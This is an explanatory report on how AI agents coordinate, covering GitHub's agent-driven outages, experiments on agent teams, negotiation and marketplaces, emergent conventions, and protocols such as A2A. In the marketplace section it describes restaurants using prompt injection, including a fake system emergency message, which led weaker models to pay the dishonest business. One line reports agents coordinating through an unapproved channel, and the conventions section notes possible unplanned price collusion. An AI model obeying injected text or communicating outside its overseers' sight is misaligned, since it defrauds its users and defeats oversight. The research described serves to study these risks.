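On GitHub, 32.5 per cent of pull requests (proposed code changes) in sampled public projects carried an AI agent's mark as of 27 September 2026, according to Amplifying's *Agent Trends*. GitHub began expanding its capacity tenfold in October 2025. By February 2026 it had decided it needed to design for 30 times its existing scale, mainly because of agents, as GitHub (2026) explained in April. Monthly commits (saved changes) then rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August.

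On 17 August, traffic to GitHub reached a new peak, and one component in a data centre failed to scale with it. *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (GitHub, 2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. Errors set off a retry loop in client software, which sent so many extra requests to one internal service that engineers had to stop the loop before they could safely restore traffic. Nine days later, a burst of events overloaded a database. GitHub (2026) acknowledges in its technical account that it had no automatic circuit breaker to slow incoming work, and that the limits its staff set by hand were at first slightly too high.

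It is harder to say how much agents contributed. GitHub blames growth, which it attributes mainly to agents, but hasn't broken down the traffic on those two days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI load breaks GitHub* asks why other companies with AI customers did not have the same trouble, and notes that GitHub was moving to Microsoft Azure at the same time. GitHub accepts that it did not add capacity soon enough. The retry loop was an ordinary software fault that would have made any overload worse.

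GitHub has since added more than 3 million processor cores and is introducing retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts across its services. It is also building an automatic circuit breaker and better ways to shed load, which means refusing some requests so that the rest succeed. Shedding load requires someone to decide whose work matters least, and a customer waiting to ship a release may disagree with that decision.

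Websites have responded by trying to tell visitors apart. Since July 2026, site owners who use Cloudflare have been able to set different rules for search bots, agents and bots that collect training data, according to Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026). Lee's *The age of agents* describes a cryptographic way to recognise agents, which is more reliable than trusting the name a program gives. But knowing that a visitor is a bot doesn't settle whether to admit it, because site owners want some bots and object to some human visitors (Cloudflare, 2026).

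Agents also make it harder to give each customer a quota. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that a server often sees only the intermediary that runs the agent, not the person using it. If 10,000 people use the same agent service, a limit of 60 requests a minute for that service leaves each person with one request every 167 minutes. A limit high enough for all of them would let one user's runaway agent consume most of it. The intermediary could identify its users, but they would lose some privacy.

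Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes bots that waste resources for both the site and the bot's owner by repeatedly fetching pages that haven't changed. Its proposed remedies include charging for access, which would discourage such visits. Cloudflare sells tools for this and would benefit if they became common, although it says it uses open standards and gives its own products no privileged access.

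A quota limits how much one customer can use but doesn't determine how that customer's agents divide it. For companies that run many agents, AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems* warns that agents left to coordinate directly can deadlock, while an arbiter that handles every interaction becomes a bottleneck. It recommends an arbiter that acts only when agents report a conflict and passes unresolved cases to a person. Shoham and Tennenholtz likewise wanted agents to need an arbiter as little as possible. AWS gives no test results for its advice, which assumes that agents will recognise and report conflicts.

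## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers have tested arrangements similar to the one AWS recommends, using agents built on language models.

A coordination method that works well for agents with one owner may fail for agents with rival owners. When agents share an owner, the main dangers are confusion and wasted effort. Agents with rival owners may also bluff, mislead or hold out for a better price.

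### One owner: a coordinator or a team of peers

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways to organise agents that share a goal:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without checking them.
- **Peers:** the agents debate in rounds until they agree.
- **Coordinator:** one agent divides the task among the others, checks their work and combines it.
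- **Hybrid:** a coordinator is in charge, but the other agents can also write to each other.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had about the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per attempt. A team therefore had to use some of its tokens for messages, while a single agent could use all its tokens on the task. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that each arrangement completed.

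| Task | Single | Independent | Peers | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because it divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another and covers less material.

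In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. When a coordinator split this task among three agents, it gave the recipe to one and told a second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used much of the budget.

The choice between a coordinator and peers mattered much less than the choice between a team and a single agent. Neither kind of team was consistently better, and their scores in the table were never more than five points apart. Both were slower than a single agent, which averaged 7 turns per task, compared with 26 for peers and 28 for coordinated teams. Hybrid teams were the slowest, at 44 turns. Misread messages and clashes over who should do what affected 12.4 per cent of hybrid teams' work, compared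 with 3.2 per cent for peers and 1.8 per cent for coordinated teams.

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a team is likely to do worse than a single agent if the single agent already completes more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The rule is rough. Peers did slightly better than a single agent at office work, despite the single agent's high score there. In a sixth set of tasks, which used a computer's command line, a single agent completed only 34 per cent, but a coordinated team completed 28 per cent. The statistical support for the rule also weakened when the researchers allowed for similarities among results from the same set of tasks. For the software and command-line tasks, each combination had only 20 attempts, so small differences there mean little.

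The model picked the best of the five arrangements for 87 per cent of combinations held back for testing, compared with 20 per cent by chance. It was much less reliable at predicting how often agents would succeed at an unfamiliar type of task.

A coordinator also doesn't have to be the strongest member of the team. In web research, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers, whichever company's models they used. This result is useful to an owner who can afford only a few expensive agents, but it comes from just one type of task.

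The need to communicate soon limits larger teams. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the researchers' formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. But in a separate test of team size, one of Google's older models did best with seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the application, which would also matter to its owner.

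### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold among peers, 5.1-fold in hybrid teams and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. A single agent already failed about half the time, so the first figure cannot mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often.

The figures are estimates of the extra work that poor coordination caused, based on records of what the agents wrote. The effect on task failure was far smaller. On average, a single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the time and independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time, about 1.2 times as often. Across the different arrangements, this factor ranged from about 1.1 to 1.3.

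The order of the arrangements still makes sense, because nobody in an independent team checks an agent's mistake before it enters the final answer, while peers can challenge it and a coordinator can reject it. Agents in independent teams left out facts they needed in 24.1 per cent of cases, compared with 11.2 per cent among peers and 8.3 per cent under a coordinator. But the measure of error growth did not help predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as how efficiently they worked. The measure is therefore weak evidence for choosing a coordinator, especially since peers completed about as many tasks.

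### When a central decision-maker does worse

In practice, members of a team often hold different information and have to share it before anyone can decide. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 tasks of this kind. In some tasks, two agents designed a menu, one knowing which ingredients were available and the other what the guests liked. In others, a leader and two workers divided ten jobs among themselves, each knowing only its own resources and some of the shared ones. All the agents in a group received the same score, so none had a reason to hide anything. They could talk for up to six rounds.

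For comparison, the researchers gave all the information to one agent, which had to decide in a single round. The best possible decision scored 100, and one that broke the rules, for instance by using ingredients that weren't there, scored zero.

The central agent usually scored higher than group discussion. When the guests' preferences were numbers, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored almost as well in discussion (95.6) as it did as a central agent (96.7). When the preferences were partly in words, it scored 56.0 in discussion and 90.7 as a central agent. Much of this loss came from the 40 per cent of cases in which the group chose a menu that broke the rules or never settled on one.

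The exceptions occurred when dividing jobs. The table gives scores for four models, all of which could use a solver for this kind of problem. The last column gives scores for agents that held a discussion even though each had all the information from the start.

| Model | Discussion, scattered information | One central agent, one round | Discussion, full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.1 | 93.4 | 99.1 |
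| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.4 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.0 | 44.8 | 96.3 |

GLM-4.7's one-point difference between the first two columns is too small to matter, but GPT-4.1-mini broke the rules in more than half of its decisions as a central agent and in only a fifth when it had to discuss them. Wang and colleagues read through such cases and found that discussion gave the agents a chance to notice and correct mistakes. The last column supports this, because every model did better with discussion even when there was no information left to exchange.

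In the job-sharing tasks, only the leader could make the final choice, so the discussion groups also had a central decision-maker. The experiments therefore compared a leader that consulted other agents over several rounds with one that had a single attempt, and they do not show that central decision-making itself is worse. They did not test a central agent that could review its own plan several times, which might have gained much of the same benefit without consulting other agents.

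Good advice also doesn't help if the agents don't follow it. In the job-sharing discussions, the solving program's last suggestion to GPT-5.1 would have scored 96.7 on average, but the model never adopted it exactly, and its own decisions scored 76.1.

Both team studies probably apply fairly well to a company that runs its own coding or research agents, though newer models may complete more of these tasks alone. The studies are much less informative about agents with rival owners. A coordinator that relies on workers to report their own resources would be easy to exploit if the workers competed, because each could claim fewer resources than it had.

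### Rival owners: bargaining over a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models playing a buyer and a seller. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller made a product for 30 a unit, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. The two sides took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and had up to ten rounds to agree.

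The researchers compared the results with a Bayesian benchmark, in which ideally rational bargainers update their beliefs after every offer. For example, an offer to buy only a few units suggests that demand is low, but a buyer with high demand might make the same offer to get a better price. The ideal bargainers account for this possibility and agree after an average of 1.25 rounds.

In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9 per cent ended in agreement. The agents captured 95.4 per cent of the possible joint profit but took an average of 2.98 rounds. The task was easier in one respect than the one in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the resale price was always well above the cost, so both sides knew that a profitable deal existed.

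The loss from extra rounds depends on the setting. The researchers told the agents that waiting reduced the value of a deal. If each round reduces it by 10 per cent, a deal worth 100 in the first round is worth 81 in the third. After such deductions, the agents captured 66 per cent of the possible profit, compared with 96 per cent for the benchmark. But software agents can complete a round in seconds, so the loss in practice may be negligible unless a person has to approve each offer.

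Weaker models made the more serious mistake of accepting contracts that lost money for one side. This happened in 19.2 per cent of their negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for middling models and none for the strongest. A buyer that expects to sell 40 units at 60 each can't earn more than 2,400 on average, so paying 2,500 loses money on average at any quantity. An owner could prevent such mistakes with a simple program that checks the profit before the agent accepts.

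The strongest models created the most value but did not always keep it. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 with Google's and 70 with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model also sold poorly against the other companies' best models, keeping only 27 per cent of the profit. Two firms that buy equally capable agents from different companies could therefore get quite different terms, and each might do better by using one company's model for buying and another's for selling.

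Instructions mattered even more than the choice of company. Of the factors the researchers varied in the main experiment, the stated cost of waiting explained 90 per cent of the differences in how the two sides split the profit. An owner in a hurry could exploit this by telling its agent to behave as though it can wait. But the researchers told both agents how patient each side was, and the agents had no reason to doubt it, while a real opponent would have reason to doubt such a claim. And if both owners tell their agents to be patient, bargaining may simply take longer, since negotiations were slowest when both sides had a low cost of waiting.

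Conversation also affected the terms. When the agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini, but the split shifted towards the seller for two of Google's models. A firm that tests an agent by chat may therefore get different terms when the agent negotiates through a form.

### Language models against specialised negotiators

The models in Liang and Xu's study faced only other language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament that included both language models and programs written or trained specifically to haggle. It took place in a simulated freight market, in which shippers have goods to move and carriers have lorries. Some of the researchers work for a freight technology company.

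The tournament combined negotiation with central arbitration. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, and each side had up to six moves. A central program then paired shippers with carriers, favouring the cheapest agreed price for each shipper and the highest for each carrier. It ensured that no shipper and carrier would both have preferred each other to the partners they were given. An agent could therefore negotiate a good deal and still lose it. For example, a shipper that agreed on $1,500 with one carrier and $1,450 with another would prefer the second, and the first might end up with no work.

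Nine specialised programs that did not use language models competed first. One had learned by trial and error in separate one-to-one negotiations. As a carrier, it found work 84 per cent of the time when carriers were scarce, 62 per cent when the market was balanced, and 16 per cent when shippers were scarce. Its training had never included a rival that could take away a deal it had already agreed, so it had not learned to account for the risk of losing a shipper after negotiating a good price.

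A second version, trained against rivals, found work as a carrier at least 92 per cent of the time in every market. But it conceded too much. As a shipper in the balanced market, it made an average profit of $788, while the other eight programs averaged between $1,039 and $1,125. In one trace, it opened close to the worst price it could accept, and the other side accepted at once. The simplest program, which followed fixed rules for making concessions, also often found work as a carrier, but at an average of $46 below the normal price for the route.

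Shippers' bargaining skill mattered less when carriers were scarce. With seven carriers for nine shippers, no two shipper programs showed a statistically clear difference in profit. An agent that does well in a balanced market may therefore offer its owner little advantage in a shortage, when the owner might most want help.

The researchers then tested nine language models on 40 simulated days in each role, in a smaller market with three of the specialised programs as rivals. One rival, OPT2, predicts the other side's next offer from its earlier ones and calculates which price has the best expected result. Another, ML2, learned to imitate OPT2's offers. Against these two, the language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons, and the other four were inconclusive. Against the third, a simple rule-based program, they won four, lost ten and had four inconclusive results. Two of the four wins came from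 models that often failed to find work. They scored zero on those days, which was better than the rule-based program's average loss.

The tournament is good evidence that a small language model should not negotiate unaided against a specialised program, but it is poor evidence about the best models now available. All nine models tested were open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the newest came out in early 2025. They ran in compressed form on a single workstation. DeepSeek-R1's 70-billion-parameter version found a match only 2.5 per cent of the time, mostly because its replies on that machine took longer than the 90-second limit. The best of the nine, Llama 3.3 70B, made an average profit of $1,264 as a shipper, more than any of the specialised programs, but the difference was not statistically clear.

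Neither bargaining study tested strong language models against specialised programs. Strong models bargained well with each other in Liang and Xu's experiment, and weak ones lost to specialised programs in the tournament. An owner could also use both, with a language model handling the conversation and a conventional program setting the prices.

### An open market where the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies the whole buying process, from finding sellers to choosing between their offers, in a simulated market built at Microsoft. In one version, 100 agents looked for meals for their customers and 300 represented Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and the purchase was worth nothing unless the restaurant provided both. A central platform handled search, messages and payments, but the agents chose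 whom to contact and which offer to accept.

When the platform gave each customer's agent the three best matches, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. They did worse when they had to write their own searches and deal with imperfect search results. When the platform returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of doing better. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many the platform returned.

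Part of the explanation may be that the agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. The advantage varied between models and was only 4.5-fold in one test with GPT-4.1, but every model strongly favoured the first offer. The order of the search results mattered much less, and the stronger models chose about equally often from each position in the list.

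Agents that take the first offer can miss better ones. A restaurant that charges $12 and replies in one second will usually beat a rival that charges $10 and replies in three. Businesses would then have a reason to spend money on faster replies rather than on lower prices or better food, much as trading firms do when an exchange processes orders one at a time. It might help if the platform held all offers for a few seconds and delivered them together, or if owners told their agents to collect at least three offers before choosing. The researchers did not test either remedy.

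The experiments tested whether dishonest businesses could mislead the agents. Some restaurants' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions for the AI in text it reads. One description imitated an emergency message from the system and claimed a rival had closed because of an *E. coli* outbreak.

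Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation attempts, and GPT-4.1 was nearly as robust. Gemini 2.5 Flash had some trouble with the strongest injected instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. Despite its resistance to manipulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some tests instead of waiting for others.

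These results apply more directly to agents with rival owners than the team experiments do, because the businesses competed for each sale. But the market was artificial, its agents did not learn from one purchase to the next, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may compare offers more carefully. A platform that wants a fair market would still need to test them, because businesses would still compete to reply first even if the platform fixed its search results. A real platform might also profit from deciding which businesses an agent sees, which the simulation did not model.

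### Conventions that nobody wrote

Agents can also coordinate without a platform or a bargain. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models would develop a convention by themselves. They used a naming game with 24 copies of a model:

1. The experiment picks two agents at random.
2. Each chooses one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice.
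3. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers its last five games, and the experiment picks a new pair.

No letter is better than another, no agent can see what the whole group is doing, and the instructions don't mention a group. Yet with all four models in the study, the whole population settled on one letter. With three of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this took no more than about 15 rounds. Larger populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

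In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a success and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a failure. Random pairing then spread the more common letter until it displaced the other. A conventional program could follow the same simple rule, and a basic mathematical model of the game behaves in much the same way.

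On their first move, the Llama 3.1 agents picked the letters Q and M about equally often, so a test of a single agent would have found no bias. By the third game, they preferred M. An agent that played M against Q, and then Q against M, went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Each game made M slightly more common, so other agents succeeded with it more often. The researchers call this a collective bias, and its strength and direction varied between models.

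Developers who test agents one at a time would miss this kind of bias. It is harmless when agents choose between two letters, but they might drift in the same way towards a rule that favours one road, one supplier or one group of customers. The experiments did not include choices with such consequences.

### How a few stubborn agents can change the rule

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a minority could overturn a convention. They started with a population that had agreed on one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The share of these stubborn agents needed varied widely between models. With Llama 3, 2 per cent of the population, or about one agent in 48, was enough to replace the weaker letter. With Llama 2, replacing a convention could take as many as 67 per cent, or 16 agents out of 24. The Llama 3.1 population sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without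 any stubborn agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

An owner could use this effect for capture by sending in a few agents that never yield, so that other agents adopt its preferred rule. It might not need a large fleet, and each agent would appear only to be following an ordinary habit. It is uncertain whether this would work against rivals. In the naming game, both agents gained equally from any match, so they lost nothing by changing letters except a few failures, whereas a delivery van that would lose its priority under a new rule has a reason to resist.

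Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its known result. They also argued that agreement was trivial because agents naturally repeat whatever has just worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models whether the instructions described a game against one player or a whole population, and every model answered one player. If the agents had stuck to the first letter that worked with that player, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed.

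The reply is convincing about the choice of letters, since the models could not have learned from any earlier study to prefer M to Q, but less convincing about the general tactic of repeating a success, which they could well have learned from their training data. The distinction hardly matters to someone running many agents, because the agents will form a convention either way and that person needs to know which one.

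A more important limitation is that every population consisted of copies of one model. In Hammond and colleagues' traffic experiment, two copies of a model that had learned opposite rules usually failed to coordinate, though they had no chance to develop a new rule over many encounters. Mixed populations of models from several companies might take longer to agree, or might follow whichever model changes its behavior least. If the agents belonged to competing sellers, a shared habit of keeping prices high would also be collusion, even if nobody had planned it.

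Agents may also find ways to coordinate outside such experiments. The AI evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated through an unapproved channel.

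## Agent protocols: what A2A and its relatives settle and what they leave open

The researchers who ran these experiments also built the channels their agents used. Agents from different companies start without a shared channel, so they need an agent protocol, a published format for finding each other and exchanging messages. Technology companies have released several such protocols since 2024, but the idea is much older.

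### Announcements, bids and awards

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed a way for computers on a network to share out work without a central scheduler. A computer with a task to hand out is its manager, and those that might do the task are potential contractors. Any computer can play either role. The exchange has three steps:

1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline.
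2. Each eligible computer ranks the announcements it has received. When it is idle, it can bid on one of them.
3. The manager awards the task to the bidder or bidders it finds most suitable and sends them the details.

Smith's example is a network of sensors that tracks vehicles. A manager needs several types of sensor spread across its area, while each sensor should report to a nearby manager to avoid communication problems. A sensor therefore waits to bid until just before the nearest manager's deadline, in case a closer manager announces a task. The manager then picks a set of bidders that covers its area, so the result takes both sides' needs into account.

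Smith left the hardest decisions to whoever uses the protocol. What counts as a satisfactory bid depends on the task, and Vidal points out in *Contract Net Task Allocation* that the standard version doesn't specify how much an agent should bid. Vidal's simple option is to bid the extra cost of the new task. If a van's route costs 40 euros and one more stop would raise that to 46, the van bids 6. Smith's computers had no reason to bid anything else because they were all working on the same problem, but rival companies would have reason to bid differently.

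The protocol also works poorly when several managers want the same contractor. Bids are binding and a contractor can have several open at once, so it may win two tasks. It then does them in the order the awards arrive. That is fine for calculations, which can wait, but not for a seat or an appointment that only one customer can have. Smith considered allowing each contractor only one open bid, but a contractor might then sit idle until a deadline passed and still not win the task.

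### How A2A passes work between agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for delegating work. Google announced it in April 2025, and the text of version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an exchange between a client agent, which requests a task, and a remote agent, which performs it. The client can't inspect the remote agent's tools, memory or plans, and sees only what the remote agent sends back.

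1. The client downloads the remote agent's card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, how to contact it and how to log in.
2. The client logs in by one of the methods on the card, such as a secret key.
3. It sends a message. The remote agent either replies at once or opens a task with its own identification number.
4. The task is "submitted" and then "working". If the remote agent needs something from the client, it changes the state to "input required" or "authorization required". The task ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected".
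5. The remote agent delivers the result as an artifact, such as a document or a set of data.

The client can check the task's state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give an address for notifications. Once a task has ended, it accepts no more messages and nobody can cancel it.

Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counts eleven operations in version 1.0. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, shows that they cover sending messages; following, listing and cancelling tasks; setting up notifications; and fetching a fuller agent card. Unlike the Contract Net, A2A has no operation for making a bid or an award. It also has no operation for holding a resource.

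### The last appointment at a clinic

Suppose a clinic has one appointment left on Friday, at 16:30, and takes bookings through an A2A agent. Ana's assistant asks for the appointment first but leaves out her insurance number, so the clinic's agent asks for it. While Ana's assistant is looking for the number, Ben's assistant sends a complete request for the same appointment.

| Step | What A2A defines | What the clinic's agent must decide |
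|---|---|---|
| Both assistants find the clinic | The card's address and format | Whether to join a directory |
| Both log in and ask for Friday | Login methods and message format | Who may book, and what proof of urgency to accept |
| The clinic's agent opens two tasks | Task numbers and states | Which patient has priority |
| Ana's task waits for her number | The state "input required" | Whether to hold the appointment for her, and for how long |
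| Ben's complete request arrives | The same format as for Ana's | Whether Ben can overtake her, and how to break a tie |
| The clinic's agent answers both | "Completed" for one, "rejected" or "failed" for the other | Whether to give reasons, another time or a place on a waiting list |

The clinic could use any of three rules to assign the appointment and still comply with A2A. If it holds appointments for five minutes, Ana gets this one, provided her assistant finds the number in time. If it accepts the first complete request, Ben gets the appointment. If it prioritizes medical need, either of them could get it.

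The clinic's agent is therefore a central arbiter, even though A2A has no central operator. The agent's decisions are also hard to check. If it rejects Ben's request without giving a reason, his assistant can't tell whether Ana asked first, was more seriously ill or knew the clinic's owner.

A2A doesn't prevent double booking either. Both tasks can end as "completed" for the same appointment unless the calendar rejects the second booking, much as the drone discovery service rejects a plan based on outdated information. A completed task can't be cancelled, so undoing the mistake would take a new exchange.

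The assistants could still bargain over the appointment through A2A. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) relies on A2A to carry negotiation and conflict resolution, but notes that the specification doesn't define either. The clinic could send both assistants a message inviting bids, but they would need to understand its bid format, which other clinics might not use. A group of clinics could publish a common format for bids and holds as an extension, since Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows that an agent can list the extensions it supports.

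### Protocols for tools, payment and legal terms

A clinic's agent needs other protocols too. It might read the calendar through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) reports tens of thousands of MCP servers, the small programs that give agents access to tools.

The clinic could take a deposit through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. As Aldridge explains, the server first rejects the request and returns a price. The client then signs a payment in a stablecoin (a digital currency designed to keep a fixed value) and resends the request. A third party settles the payment before the server fulfills the request.

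| Function | Protocol | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access | MCP | How an agent finds and uses tools and data |
| Delegation | A2A | How one agent gives work to another and follows its progress |
| Payment | x402 | How an agent pays for a single request without opening an account |
| Identity and reputation | ERC-8004 (draft) | Public registers of agents, clients' feedback and checks on agents' work |
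| Turns in a conversation | Open Floor Protocol | How agents request, grant, revoke and yield the turn to speak |
| Legal terms | Autonomy Under Law Architecture (proposal) | Legal infrastructure for autonomous systems |

The legal side is the least settled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes the architecture in the last row, notes that A2A standardises messages and task coordination, but that the parties need further arrangements to give each other legal authority. Suppose the clinic charges 40 euros for a missed appointment. Ana's assistant can accept that condition in a message, but A2A doesn't settle whether Ana would owe the money if she missed her appointment.

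### Is allocation the missing layer?

Aldridge argued in September 2026 that agents now have standards for reaching a resource, paying for it and identifying themselves, but none for deciding who gets it when many agents want it. Aldridge compared MCP, x402 and ERC-8004 but not A2A. Including A2A strengthens the claim because A2A, which was built for agents to deal with each other, also leaves that decision to the resource's owner.

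The Open Floor Protocol is a partial exception because it helps allocate one scarce resource, the turn to speak. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) explains that the protocol includes messages for requesting, granting, revoking and yielding the floor. These messages don't by themselves determine who should speak first when two agents request the floor at the same time.

An allocation layer needs messages that let agents make and answer claims, and a rule for choosing between those claims. The same distinction applies to the Contract Net, for which Smith defined the messages but left the rule to the user. A2A has neither messages for claims nor a rule for choosing between them. The drone standard F3548 has both, because it defines how providers exchange plans and lets the regulator decide which plan has priority. The general-purpose protocols therefore lack an allocation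 layer, but some systems that agents use have one.

A general-purpose protocol probably shouldn't contain the rule for who gets priority, because a clinic has good reason to put the sickest patient first, while a restaurant can serve whoever books first. Standard messages would still be useful to both. If every clinic used the same format for a message such as "held until 14:05", an assistant could compare several appointments without losing the first one it found.

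Aldridge also proposes a rule under which each agent reports how much weight it gives a few features, such as price and battery life, instead of ranking every product. A program finds the combination of features on which the products differ most, scores the products and the agents on it, and matches them in order of score. In 100 simulated markets, 15.6 per cent of agents got a product worse than they could expect from a random draw, compared with 50.3 per cent under random allocation.

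But this rule works best when agents want different things. Its fairness guarantee requires the number of agents that favour high-scoring products to equal the number of those products, which happened in only 22 of the 100 markets. In another test, ten shoppers all favoured the better headphones, but only six of the ten pairs were above average, and the program correctly reported that it couldn't satisfy everyone. The clinic has the same problem in its simplest form, because whoever doesn't get the appointment would have preferred a coin toss.

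Aldridge acknowledges that agents can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Aldridge is affiliated with AbleBlox, a company developing one of the trading systems in the survey, and so has a commercial interest in new market designs.

### Equal budgets and reusable credits

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. For example, if two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date, one can give way and the other pays it in this currency. The assistant that gave way can later spend the payment on something its user cares about more.

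The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody would prefer another person's share, including any money left over, to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and the appointment is worth 60 credits to Ana and 35 to Ben. Ana wins the auction and pays the clinic a price p.

- Ben has 100 credits. Ana's share would be worth 35 + (100 − p) to him, which is no more than 100 if p is at least 35.
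- Ana's share is worth 60 + (100 − p) to her, which is at least as much as Ben's 100 credits if p is no more than 60.

Any price from 35 to 60 passes the test. A second-price auction would charge Ana 35, so Ben would be equally content with either share.

Equal budgets stop richer users from outbidding others, but they don't make the agents equally good at bidding. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would need another way to take part. A more basic problem for a clinic is that bids measure how much patients will give up for an appointment, not how ill they are. Ben might need the appointment more but have spent his credits the week before.

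Credits may suit companies that trade the same kind of resource every day. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) designs a credit market for airport slots. Airlines receive their slots well in advance, but the airport's capacity on the day is uncertain. An airline that gives up capacity in one period earns credits to use in another. The auction divides the airlines into groups, finds a price in each, and charges everyone the lowest of these prices. This can limit any one airline's influence on the price, but it rules out some trades between groups.

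### An exchange for offers

In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) built a system that supplies the messages A2A lacks. Each personal agent connects through a gateway that checks its identity, the format of its messages and how many it sends. One agent then calls for proposals, the others make offers, and the first agent accepts or rejects them, as in the Contract Net. The first agent's owner can choose between policies that close quickly and one that waits for every offer. Waiting could reduce the advantage of replying first, which was large in the Magentic Marketplace experiments.

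The researchers tested the exchange with 5, 9 and 12 agents making offers. In two-minute trials under the loosest policy, the average delay rose from 1–3 milliseconds with 5 agents to 5–7 milliseconds with 12. In a 12-hour trial with 12 agents, the delay averaged about 6 milliseconds and didn't increase over time.

These trials tested the message system more than the negotiation. The agents were simple scripts, not language models, which would usually take far longer to reply than the messages took to travel. In the two-minute trials of the strictest policy, no agent accepted an offer. The 12-hour trial had 1,612 calls for proposals and 9,672 offers, which equals 12 offers for each of 806 calls, or half the total. The other half apparently received none, as did half the calls in the short trial of that policy with 12 agents. The reported completion rate of 100 per cent seems to leave those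 calls out.

Lorenzoni and colleagues conclude that stricter policies improve fairness, but they measured only delays and numbers of messages and offers. They also describe the policies inconsistently, since the "low" policy accepts the first valid offer in one passage and the "medium" policy does in another. The exchange can evidently carry offers steadily for 12 hours, but it is unknown whether it would give resources to the agents that need them most.

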